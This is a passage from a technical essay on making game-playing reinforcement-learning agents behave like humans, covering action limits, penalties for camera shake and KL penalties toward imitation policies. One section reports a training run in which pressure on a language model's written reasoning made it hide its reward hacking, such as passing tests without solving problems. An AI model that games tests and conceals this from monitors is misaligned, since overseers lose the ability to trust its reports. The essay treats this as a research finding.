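Control on several fronts needs its own limit. One approach is to block all orders for a short time whenever the agent switches from one part of the map to another. Suppose each order takes 0.25 seconds and each switch blocks orders for 0.5 seconds. On a single front, the agent can give four orders a second. If it rotates among three fronts and gives two orders on each, every visit takes one second and the whole round takes three. The agent then gives only two orders a second in total, and a Stalker that comes under attack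 just after the agent has left may have to wait more than two seconds for help.

Laboratory measurements are a poor guide to the size of the time penalty for switching fronts. People take about a tenth of a second longer when they switch between two ways of classifying characters, but a player who turns to another battle also has to take in a new scene. A better measure is the time, taken from replays, between a professional's last order on one front and the first useful order on the next. This includes the time spent moving the camera, so a designer who already penalizes the agent for camera movement should subtract that time.

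Software also has to detect a switch, and a simple rule is to count one whenever two successive orders go to units more than one screen apart. Under free selection, the agent could avoid the penalty by ordering units on all three fronts with one action, so the rule works only with box selection or a separate penalty for each group in the order.

The December 2018 agents averaged about 30 context switches a minute over whole games, so that figure doesn't show how often they switched during the three-front fight.

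### Movement from simulated bodies

Work on simulated bodies suggests that designers can often make an agent aim like a human by building the cause of human inaccuracy into the interface, instead of penalising every movement that looks wrong.

Fischer and colleagues trained an agent to control a model of the human shoulder, arm and hand with seven kinds of joint movement. It had to touch targets with its index finger, and its reward depended only on how quickly it did so. The researchers did not show it any human movements or penalise it for moving unnaturally. They did add two kinds of noise to its muscle signals. In the usual form of such a model, the joints receive

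u · (1 + 0.103 · ε₁) + 0.185 · ε₂

where u is the signal that the agent chose, and ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first noise term grows with the signal, while the second is always present.

Rewarding speed alone made learning difficult, because an agent that never reaches the target can't tell a good movement from a bad one. Training therefore began with targets 60 centimetres across and shrank them to less than two centimetres as the agent improved.

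Fischer and colleagues tested the trained agent against Fitts's law with 13 targets arranged in a circle, following a standard for testing pointing devices. The difficulty ranged from one to four bits, and the finger had to stay inside each target for a tenth of a second. Across 6,500 movements, the median movement time rose with difficulty in an almost straight line (R² = 0.9986), as the law predicts. Individual times varied more, especially for the easiest targets.

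The agent also slowed down on tight curves, as people do. People draw at a speed roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, an exponent of about 0.33. When the agent traced an ellipse as fast as it could, the fitted exponent was 0.35, and the relationship explained 71 per cent of the variation. The agent accelerated and braked smoothly when moving towards targets, and it approached hard targets quickly before making small corrections.

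These results show that a realistic body, noise and time pressure are enough to produce several regularities of human movement. The noise may not have been solely responsible, because the weight of the arm and the slow response of the muscles also restrict movement. All 6,500 movements succeeded despite the noise. The agent always knew exactly where its arm was, so it could slow down and correct its errors. A designer should therefore check how long such an agent takes to hit small targets, as well as how often it misses.

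Later work tested whether simulated arms also need a penalty for effort. In a first study, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, trained 60 agents to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The same team then trained more than 500 on five tasks, including pointing, tracking and typing, and Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, reported the results. The general form of the reward was

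reward = bonus for success − distance penalty − effort penalty

with a separate weight on each term. Agents with the bonus and the distance penalty succeeded in at least 90 per cent of pointing trials without any penalty for effort. They were not consistently faster than agents with one, so the missing penalty did not lead to a rush. A heavy effort penalty did more harm. In the button task, three of the four effort formulas made agents fail when their weight exceeded ten, and some of the arms hardly moved.

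Without the penalty, some agents pressed the red button with the back of the hand, which a person could do but normally wouldn't. A larger effort penalty could prevent this. Realistic muscles rule out impossible movements but still allow several odd ones, and the reward affects which of these the agent learns.

Selder and colleagues warn that adding a new penalty for each unwanted behaviour tends to make rewards overly complex and "overfitted". They also consider their results consistent with an earlier finding that an arm trained without an effort penalty follows Fitts's law. That support is indirect because they measured success, completion time and distance from the target, and used videos to judge how natural the movements looked.

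None of these agents played a strategy game. Training a single arm model took 12 to 72 hours on a workstation, so attaching one to every agent in a StarCraft league would take a lot of computation. A designer could instead run the arm model in advance, record how long it takes to reach targets of different sizes and distances, and use those times in the simpler simulated mouse.

### Endlessly shifting limits

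The former semi-professional who discounted the controls also objected to the whole effort to make such matches fair, because critics would always find another difference between the agent and a human. Even with a fair action rate, they could complain that the agent selects units with perfect precision. If designers then gave it a virtual mouse, critics could point out that human eyes can't take in an entire screen at once.

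Optimisation makes this objection stronger, because an agent with a slow mouse may learn to rely more on keyboard commands, and one with a narrow focus may learn to rely more on memory. There may also be no human standard for mechanical skill separate from decision-making. A footballer can decide where to run and then run as fast as possible, but nearly every click in a StarCraft battle requires a new decision. A test of clicking speed leaves out those decisions, and a replay doesn't separate them from speed.

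The objection is right if the aim is an exactly equal contest. But a researcher who wants to measure strategy doesn't need equality and can set the agent's limits below human level. The agent might get half a professional's action rate, twice the aiming error and a longer delay when switching fronts. If it still beats professionals, better mechanics are unlikely to be the reason, and the exact human limits no longer matter much. In 2019, some spectators asked for such a match, in which an agent with clearly poor mechanics would win through its decisions.

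AlphaStar's results suggest that at least one limit can be tightened with little loss of strength, since halving its action cap barely changed its rating against other programs. Nobody knows whether it could also have played well with sub-human aiming and attention. Korzekwa writes that beating professionals at an indisputably human or sub-human speed might be very difficult, or might take only a couple more weeks of training.

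Low limits are convincing only if they cover every advantage that could plausibly win the game. An agent with half the usual number of actions can still use each one to control an army on three fronts. Very low limits also change which strategies are worth trying. A raid with invisible aircraft depends on withdrawing them at the right moment, so an agent with clumsy controls should avoid it. The match would then test strategy in a narrower game than the one professionals play.

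A defeat under such limits is hard to interpret because the agent may have planned well but lost through bad aim. Researchers can investigate by relaxing one limit at a time and retraining the agent. If it starts winning when its aim is allowed to be more accurate, with the other limits unchanged, its strategy was good enough to win only with the better aim.

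## Writing and tuning a penalty for inhuman behaviour

An agent shakes its view by making ordinary turns, so a designer who wants less shaking usually needs a penalty rather than an interface limit. The designer needs a definition of the behaviour, software that detects it during play, and a weight that sets how much reward the agent loses for each instance. After adding the penalty, the designer has to watch what the agent does in place of the penalised behaviour.

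### From a recording to a detector

The easiest way to find inhuman behaviour is to watch the agent. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that run to a target in a commercial combat game. Earlier researchers had given two such agents a reward of 1 for arriving and smaller rewards for getting closer, with penalties of 1 for dying and 0.01 for every step. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably, but in recordings they swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The reward discouraged these faults only to the extent that they wasted time.

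Ho and colleagues chose shaking and spinning, which human players tend to avoid because both are tiring. Their shaking detector looks at the agent's last eight actions, each of which turns left, turns right or does neither. It counts every change between left and right, ignoring pauses, and divides by seven, the most changes that eight actions can contain. The sequence left, right, pause, left, left, right, pause, pause contains three changes, so its cost is 3/7. The spinning detector adds a cost of 1 whenever the agent completes a full circle. The total cost at step t is

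C(t) = C_shake(t) + α · C_spin(t)

where α sets the importance of spinning relative to shaking. Ho and colleagues set α to 1.

When α is 1, constant shaking is penalised more heavily than constant spinning. If an agent turns left and then immediately right, seven successive windows contain that change of direction, and each adds 1/7 to the penalty, for a total of 1. A full circle also adds 1 but takes longer. If a circle takes five turning actions, constant spinning adds 0.2 per action and constant shaking adds 1.

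The shaking detector also misses shaking with long enough pauses between turns. If an agent turns left, pauses for seven actions and then turns right, the two turns never fall in the same window, so the agent receives no penalty. The agents in the researchers' first game, Banana Collector, chose about 12.5 actions a second, so an agent could twitch from side to side every 0.64 seconds for the whole game without a penalty. A window of 20 actions would catch this, with a penalty of about 0.63 per change of direction. But it would also penalise an agent that looked left, waited half a second and looked right, as a person might at a junction.

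### A weight that follows the score

Choosing the penalty's weight by hand is slow. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes Roy and colleagues' work on game characters, calls manual reward design "a counter-intuitive process that requires several iterations" and warns that agents tend to exploit the resulting reward.

Ho and colleagues instead let the weight depend on how well the agent is playing. At each step, the agent receives

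adjusted reward = r(t) − Λ · C(t)

where r(t) is the game's own reward and Λ is the weight:

Λ = W / (1 + e^(−(V_avg − V_th) / h))

Here V_avg is the agent's average score over its last ten games, V_th is the score the designer wants to protect, W is the maximum weight, and h controls how gradually the weight rises. Suppose an agent without penalties would score 50. The designer sets V_th at 40, which is 80 per cent of that score, as Ho and colleagues suggest, and chooses W = 1 and h = 2.

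| Average score | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.50 |
| 44 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

An untrained agent can therefore shake almost freely while it learns the game. This reduces the risk that it learns to avoid the penalty without learning the task, as the penalised agents did in the μRTS harvesting experiment. Ho and colleagues also tried a version that calculates the weight from a Lagrange multiplier. This version is closer to the constrained problem they wanted to solve, but it updates the multiplier only when the policy is stable, and they found stability hard to judge.

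In Banana Collector, an agent has 2,000 steps to collect yellow bananas, which earn a point each, and avoid blue ones, which lose a point each. Ho and colleagues trained agents with no penalty, with a fixed penalty weight of 1 and with each adaptive weight, repeating each setting three times. They published the results as curves without exact scores, so the table gives only the ranking of the settings.

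| Penalty weight | Score | Shaking | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | Most | Most |
| Fixed at 1 | Clearly lowest | Almost none | Close to the unpenalised agent by the end |
| Adaptive, by the formula above | Slightly below the highest | Much less | Almost none |
| Adaptive, by Lagrange multiplier | Slightly below the highest | Less again, about the human level | Almost none |

Eight people also played 80 games in total, and all four kinds of agent outscored them.

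Ho and colleagues explain that the shaking penalty dominated the fixed-weight agent's reward, so the agent prioritised shaking less and kept spinning. The detector's arithmetic supports this. With a weight of 1, a single change of direction cancels out the reward for a yellow banana. An agent can look around by turning in a full circle, which incurs the same penalty as one change of direction, while looking left, then right, then left again incurs twice that penalty.

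The experiment tried only one fixed weight, so it is a weak test of fixed weights in general. A fixed weight of 0.1, or a larger α, might have done nearly as well as the adaptive methods. Another remedy is the constrained approach of Roy and colleagues, which gives each requirement its own multiplier. If spinning had its own limit, the weight on spinning would rise until the agent spun less, however large the penalty for shaking was.

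Ho and colleagues also tested the first adaptive method in four other first-person games. In a game of collecting objects and a puzzle with keys and doors, the penalised agent scored about as well as the unpenalised one and hardly shook or spun. In laser tag, the unpenalised agent shook and spun a lot early in training but had nearly stopped by the end, so the penalty made little difference to the finished agent. An odd habit that appears early in training may therefore go away without a penalty.

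The fourth game was a water maze, where the agent has to find a hidden platform. The agent's score kept rising and falling, which Ho and colleagues attribute to the adaptive weight. When the agent scored well, the weight grew, and the larger penalty discouraged the turning it needed to search. It then found fewer platforms and its score fell, which lowered the weight again. On average, this agent scored higher than the fixed-weight agent and lower than the unpenalised one. A steadier weight might stop the swings, but the agent would still need to turn in order to search.

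### How human judges rated the result

Ho and colleagues measured success with the same detectors they used in the penalty. Milani and colleagues added three penalties to the reward of one of the earlier navigation agents, then measured success by asking people.

| Fault in the recordings | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Wild camera swings and sudden turns | For each change of camera angle above a threshold |
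| Running into walls | 0.05 per collision |
| Moving too slowly | 0.01 for each step that covers less than 220 map units |

The penalty for a collision equals the penalty for five ordinary steps, or about one second of play. So the agent still gains by brushing against a wall if this saves more than a second.

They also gave the agent 14 actions instead of 8. The earlier agents could stand still, move forward, or turn by 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side. The new one could turn by 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees. After training, all the agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so differences in skill should not have influenced the judges.

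Each judge watched six pairs of videos, each pair showing a person and an agent, and chose which of the two moved more like a human. Fifty judges saw each of the two earlier agents, and their median accuracy was 0.83 for both, or five correct choices out of six. For the new agent, 92 judges had a median accuracy of 0.50, the result expected from guessing.

Milani and colleagues added the penalties and the extra actions together, so nobody can tell how much the penalties contributed. The judges mentioned smoothness of movement more than any other quality, and either change could have improved it. An agent that needs to turn 18 degrees but has no turn smaller than 30 has to overshoot and correct itself, which looks jerky whatever the reward. Separating the effects would have required two more agents, one with only the penalties and one with only the extra actions. Until someone runs that comparison,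 a designer with a jerky agent should check whether the interface permits smooth movement before adding a penalty.

The test of human-likeness is also fairly coarse. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs of videos, so their 552 choices depend on six recordings of the agent. The judges could be slightly better than chance at telling the agent from a person and still have a median score of three out of six.

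A penalty should not always eliminate a fault, because some faults can look human. One judge saw a character bump into a wall and correct itself, and took this as "something humans do when they get distracted". A collision penalty large enough to prevent every bump would remove that sign of a human player. Judges who were bad at spotting the agents were more likely to describe inhuman movement as smooth, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly.

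Some judges pictured a person walking in the real world, while others pictured someone playing a video game. Of 53 comments that Milani and colleagues checked for these references, 11 clearly referred to video-game play, 2 to real life and 40 to neither. The designer has to decide which kind of human the agent should resemble before penalising movements such as running sideways to dodge, which a player may do but few people do in the street.

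### Penalising effort in robot hands

Shaking and spinning are specific faults. A more general approach penalises effort, on the theory that people avoid unnecessary work and that an agent that does the same will move like one. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, tested this on simulated robot hands with 20 driven joints each. They subtracted

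penalty = c₁ · ‖τ‖² + c₂ · τ · q̇

where τ is the list of torques at the joints and q̇ the list of speeds at which the joints move. The first term is the sum of the squared torques, and the second is the mechanical power that the joints deliver. They set c₁ to 0.01 and c₂ to 0.02, multiplied by the typical size of the task's reward.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column is for agents that Ding and colleagues trained instead with a score learned from human judgements.

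| Task | No penalty | Effort penalty | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a thrown object | 74% | 63% | 62% |
| Passing an object between hands | 83% | 78% | 79% |
| Twisting off a bottle cap | 63% | 0% | 58% |
| Taking the cap off a pen | 66% | 38% | 78% |
| Average | 71% | 45% | 69% |

Success varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The bottle cap is the clearest case, because every run with the effort penalty failed.

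The penalised hands made fewer unnecessary movements, but they still looked unnatural. The fingers that should have twisted the bottle cap stayed almost straight. In the catching task the fingers twisted oddly, and in the other two tasks some fingers stretched out strangely.

The formula may explain why the fingers went stiff. A joint that holds still has zero speed, so its power term is zero however hard it pushes. Because torques are squared, spreading a force over several joints is penalised less than concentrating it in one. A torque of 2 at one joint adds 4 units to the penalty, while a torque of 1 at each of two joints adds only 2. Neither rule describes how a person opens a bottle. Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem with plain torque penalties in simulated walking, and got better results with an estimate of muscular effort.

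Ding and colleagues tried only one pair of weights, matched to the scale of each task's reward. A lower weight might have preserved performance on the bottle cap task, but it would have restrained the fingers less. They also judged the penalised movements by eye and did not report ratings from their human evaluators.

The learned score is based on people's opinions instead of a formula. Five people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like hand in each, and a neural network learned to predict their choices from a third of a second of joint positions and commands. Ding and colleagues added the network's score to the task reward, retrained the agents and repeated the process four times, with 1,000 comparisons in each round. In the final evaluation, the same five people preferred the retrained hands in 36 per cent of comparisons and the original ones in 13 per cent, and could not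 decide in the rest. Other people might disagree with them. Average success over 17 tasks fell from 55 to 47 per cent.

People can recognise a strangely bent finger without being able to define what makes it strange, so a learned score is useful where no formula fits. But an agent can exploit a learned score just as it can a formula. When Ding and colleagues left out the task reward and trained hands mainly on the learned score, the hands scored highly for human-likeness but did badly at their tasks.

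### Diagnosing a failed penalty

Penalties fail in four main ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the training records.

| Failure | Measured cost | Task score | What recordings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Hardly falls | Unchanged | The old behaviour |
| Too strong | Falls almost to zero | Falls sharply | An agent that does little |
| Near variant | Falls | Unchanged | Much the same behaviour in a form the detector misses |
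| Displacement | Falls | Often unchanged | A different fault, or nothing unusual |

If a penalty is too weak, raising its weight helps only if the detector measures the behaviour the penalty targets, so the designer should first check that the detector responds to the recordings that prompted the penalty.

An agent that does nothing may have faced the penalty before it learned the task, or may be unable to do the task without the penalised behaviour. To find out which, the designer can train an agent without the penalty and then introduce it gradually. If the score holds up, the original penalty came too early. If the score collapses as the penalised behaviour decreases, as tends to happen in the water maze, the agent needs some of that behaviour and the designer has to allow it.

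Near variants and displacement are harder to catch because the training records suggest that the penalty has worked. The twitch with a seven-action pause is a near variant, and a new rule against it may lead the agent to another variant just outside that rule. Each added rule also brings another weight to tune, so Selder and colleagues' warning about overfitted rewards applies. In displacement, the agent replaces the penalised behaviour with another that brings the same benefit. An agent penalised for shaking the camera to look around might walk in small circles instead, which a camera-shake detector would not detect.

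### Training pressure on written reasoning

Displacement is especially hard to notice when the penalty removes the evidence that the designer relied on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar problem. One training run acted directly on the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, and the model became less open about its reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

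The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

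The drop in wording greatly exaggerates any improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 silently and 89 openly. If shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. The comparison run is evidence only about the wording, so ordinary training may have caused the increase in hacking.

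This case concerned shortcuts rather than human-likeness, and a model that writes out its reasoning is very different from a game agent that moves a camera. But a game agent could also learn to pass a detector without changing the behaviour that matters. Bots in Unreal Tournament 2004 are recognisable because they collect items without looking at them. If a designer penalised that, an agent could learn to turn its view to each item for a single frame and otherwise play as before.

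Hiding the reasoning from the training process, as in the comparison run, probably keeps it more useful as evidence of what the model is doing. A game designer can similarly write two detectors for the same fault, use one to set the penalty, and only record the output of the other. If the penalised measure keeps falling while the recorded one stays level, the agent has probably learned to avoid the penalised detector.

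## Keeping the agent close to recorded human behaviour

A detector catches only the faults its designer thought of. Recordings of people can avoid this problem, because they show what people do without anyone having to list what people avoid. Designers can train an imitation policy on the recordings and penalise the agent by subtracting reward as it departs from that policy. They can also restrict the agent to actions learned from the recordings.

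### A penalty for departing from human play

For each situation, the imitation policy τ gives the probability that a person would take each action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's policy π departs from it:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum runs over all possible actions a. The result is zero when the two policies match, and its unit is the nat. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the agent maximises

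expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the best policy, π, multiplies the human probability of each action by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. This makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) · e^(r(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the human probability of action a, r(a) is its reward, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

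Suppose an agent in a battle can either give orders at a normal pace, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or give a rapid burst of orders, with an 80 per cent chance. People choose the burst in 1 per cent of such moments. The table shows the best policy at four weights, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0.

| Weight λ | How often the agent bursts | Chance of winning | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
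| 1 | 1.3% | 50.4% | 0.0005 nats |
| 0.1 | 17% | 55% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.05 | 80% | 74% | 3.2 nats |
| 0.03 | 99.6% | 79.9% | 4.6 nats |

Halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the agent's bursts from occasional to habitual, so a designer who sets the weight slightly too low may get a very different agent.

The penalty also grows slowly as an action becomes rarer among humans. If people burst once in a hundred such moments, the penalty for always bursting is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If they burst once in a million, it is 13.8 nats, so making the burst ten thousand times rarer only triples the penalty. At a weight of 0.02, the agent would still choose the one-in-a-million burst 77 per cent of the time. The penalty rules out only actions with a human probability of exactly zero, which neural networks rarely assign to a possible action.

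### AlphaStar's human prior

AlphaStar began reinforcement learning as a copy of its imitation policy, and a KL penalty kept it near that policy throughout training. The main agents also sometimes received extra rewards for following a build order from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues used human data mainly to help the agent explore and to keep its strategies varied, and this made the agent stronger. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data rated 149, and one that started from the imitation policy but trained without the KL penalty rated 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. These runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so the penalty might make the agent somewhat weaker later on.

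What the agent had learned from human games, which Vinyals and colleagues call the "human prior", also acted as a soft limit alongside AlphaStar's hard cap on actions. They credit it for the fact that the agent seemed to make little use of superhuman unit selection. This could last only while the gain from such selection stayed below the penalty for departing from human play. A direct test would be to train an agent without the penalty and count how often it selects units in ways no human could.

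Two smaller StarCraft II projects give some support to the idea that imitation restrains an agent. *TStarBot-X*, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), describes an agent with no special control on its action rate. The agent started from an imitation policy, and a penalty kept it close to that policy during the first four minutes of each game. It averaged 202 APM and peaked at 553, both below the figures for AlphaStar's Zerg agent, and beat two Master-level players 5–0 and 4–1. In *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), one of three agents developed the most unusual strategy, presumably because it trained without a KL penalty. Both projects used far less computation than DeepMind, so they are weak evidence of what stronger optimisation would find.

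The interface also determines the form in which an agent imitates human decisions. Han and colleagues' agent could select units and give them an order in a single action, and 80 to 85 per cent of its actions were effective. An earlier version had to select units first and then give the order, as people do, and only about 50 per cent of its imitation policy's actions were effective. An agent that stays close to its imitation policy can therefore keep any advantage the interface gave that policy.

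### Lowering the weight to win more

Designers who care mainly about strength have a reason to weaken the penalty. Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, trained agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee with a KL penalty towards an imitation policy. After a first run at a weight of 0.1, their smaller agent won none of 34 games against the strongest general version of a rival program, Slippi-AI. In a second run they cut the weight to 0.003, and the agent won all 24 games against the same version with characters Slippi-AI had trained to play.

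The second run also changed the learning objective, the opponents and how far ahead the agent valued rewards, so the lower weight may not have caused the improvement. Two sister runs at weights of 0.01 and 0.03 also improved greatly, which suggests that the exact weight mattered little in that range. The agents had no added reaction delay, while most of their opponents acted 18 to 24 frames late. Janati and colleagues left the delay out because they wanted the strongest possible player.

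### Human-like search in board games

A KL penalty can also apply while an agent plays. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined policies that imitate humans with search, in which a program looks ahead at the results of possible moves. In chess and Go, they used a standard search method that already behaves much as if it had a KL penalty, and varied how strongly the imitation policy guided it.

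A moderate amount of search made the programs both stronger and more human-like. For chess players rated about 1900, the imitation policy alone predicted 53.2 per cent of moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3 per cent, but accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent when the human policy had the least influence. Some settings predicted human moves better than the imitation policy did while also winning more than 90 per cent of games against it. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which an imitation policy does badly without search.

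Jacob and colleagues used an explicit penalty in Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent better than search without a penalty and also predicted human orders better.

An agent can therefore become more humanlike without playing worse, at least when it starts out weaker than the people it copies. But these programs play turn-based games, so the experiments don't test limits on speed or precision. A program that predicts a person's most likely move well may also still make the rare moves that a human limit is supposed to exclude.

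### Choosing only from human sequences

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used a hard restriction. They cut human recordings into overlapping sequences of eight or nine actions and trained a neural network to compress them. The network's encoder turns a situation and the sequence a person performed in it into a list of numbers. The network replaces that list with the nearest entry in a small "codebook", and a decoder reconstructs the sequence from that entry and the situation. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder until the reconstructed sequences resemble the originals.

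The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can choose only which of 8 or 16 codebook entries to use. The decoder turns the entry into a sequence, and the agent carries out the whole sequence before choosing again. The agent can't select any other movement, however much reward that movement would earn. This restriction keeps the agent close to human behaviour only if the decoder's output is close to it, and the decoder may produce a sequence that no person performed when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

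Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer in a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. Each task had 25 human recordings, 22 for training and three for testing. One of their measures of similarity to humans, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses two recordings in time to match them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. They scaled it so that a random agent scores 0 and human recordings compared with one another score 1. Another measure compared how often the agent and the humans were in each kind of state, regardless of order, and gave similar results.

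The table shows the effect on RLPD, the most successful of the three learning methods they tried.

| Task | Success, free actions | Success, human sequences | Likeness, free actions | Likeness, human sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 96% | 93% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Hammer | 100% | 56% | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Pen | 62% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Ball | 14% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Average | 68% | 52% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

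The restriction lowers performance partly because the agent moves at a human pace. People took 451 steps on average to hammer in the nail, but the agents had only 200. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, the restricted agent's success rate rose from 56 to 72 per cent. On the door task, it succeeded nearly as often as the free agent but earned less reward because it opened the door more slowly. With the two weaker learning methods, the restriction raised average success, presumably because a few useful sequences are easier to explore than every possible hand movement.

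Nineteen people also watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. They chose the restricted RLPD agent 39 per cent of the time and the unrestricted one 24 per cent. Both figures would have been about 50 per cent if people couldn't tell the difference. In a second test, which could pair two agents, people judged the restricted agent more human-like in 71 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 74 per cent for the human demonstrations.

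The method depends heavily on its recordings. When Guo and colleagues kept only the quarter of the door recordings with the lowest rewards, the success rate fell from 93 to 3 per cent. They suggested that human sequences could replace hand-set delays in real-time strategy games, but did not test this.

### Human parts in an inhuman whole

Limiting an agent to short human sequences doesn't limit how it combines them. Suppose a StarCraft professional sometimes gives four orders in 0.4 seconds, and this burst becomes one of the allowed sequences. The agent could repeat it without pause and play the whole game at 600 APM. It could also alternate human glances to the left and right without pause, producing the camera shake that designers try to remove, or take its fast sequences from one player and its accurate ones from another.

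Even in Guo and colleagues' small tasks, an attempt of 200 steps allows 16²², or about 3 × 10²⁶, different combinations, because it involves about 22 choices among 16 sequences. The training recordings contain 22 of these combinations.

Longer sequences leave fewer joins. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the average likeness score rose from 0.46 with single actions to 0.56 with sequences of nine, and the success rate rose from 25 to 52 per cent. But an agent can't respond to anything new until its sequence ends. Even a sequence of several seconds doesn't show how a person paces a whole game, so a designer who uses this method for a game would still need a rate cap over longer windows.

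A KL penalty deals with repetition better, because it adds up over the game. If people burst in 1 per cent of battles, bursting in fifty battles out of fifty adds 50 × 4.6 = 230 nats to the penalty. This assumes that the imitation policy treats each battle separately. After ten bursts, an imitation policy with a memory, like AlphaStar's, may assign a high probability to an eleventh, because the first ten suggest an unusually fast player. Further bursts then add very little to the penalty.

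### Why a predictive model may permit inhuman behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) made a general argument from this kind of weakness in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An imitation policy learns to give high probability to what people did, but it doesn't learn to give zero probability to what they would never do, because a finite set of recordings can't show that something never happens. If people never take an action and the imitation policy gives it a chance of one in a thousand, an agent that takes it once in a thousand times incurs no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from real people's behaviour is infinite.

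Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Suppose one rule is "play as the professionals in the recordings do" and another is "play as they do until an opponent builds no army, then do whatever wins most often". If no recording contains such an opponent, both rules fit the data equally well, and the predictor gives the first more weight only because its program is shorter. If the second rule's program is 20 bits longer, that rule gets about a millionth of the first rule's weight.

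An agent can therefore wait for the new event and then switch to the second rule. The switch adds about 14 nats of divergence from the predictor, and later actions add very little because the predictor soon shifts its probability to the second rule. According to the theorem, after an event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed bound. The bound is small only if short programs can describe the event, the reward and a number that depends on the reward target and on the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

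No real system is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers first used an ordinary KL penalty, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. They then built a fixed KL budget into the agent's network so that the agent could not exceed it.

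With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the reward model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so further empty lines used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agents did this less reliably. The 20-nat agents were silent for a larger share of the time in longer conversations, so a budget can be loose over a whole conversation even if it looks strict per word.

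A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents were probably further from people than from the model of people. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can use its budget once, to switch to a simple pattern. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, which may explain the result just as well as the predictor's uncertainty does.

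Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitation policy as a remedy. It keeps every reasonably plausible model of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true model is among those kept, the agent is at least as close to real people as its KL penalty indicates, and it never does anything those people would never do. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. It also suits a game badly because a player can't stop mid-battle to ask for help, although the agent needs to ask less often over time.

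### Rare outcomes with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found another way for an agent to stay close to its reference policy and still go wrong. This can happen when the reward is sometimes far too high by mistake, as when a glitch in a game gives millions of points. It depends on how quickly such errors become rarer as they get larger. If they become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, their distribution is heavy-tailed.

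Suppose the reference policy gains at least t undeserved points with probability 1/t³, a heavy-tailed distribution. The agent can raise its average by 10 points with a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 points or a 0.001 per cent chance of a million. The table compares the KL divergence under this distribution with that under a light-tailed one, where the probability is e^(−t).

| How the agent gains 10 points on average | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
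|---|---|---|
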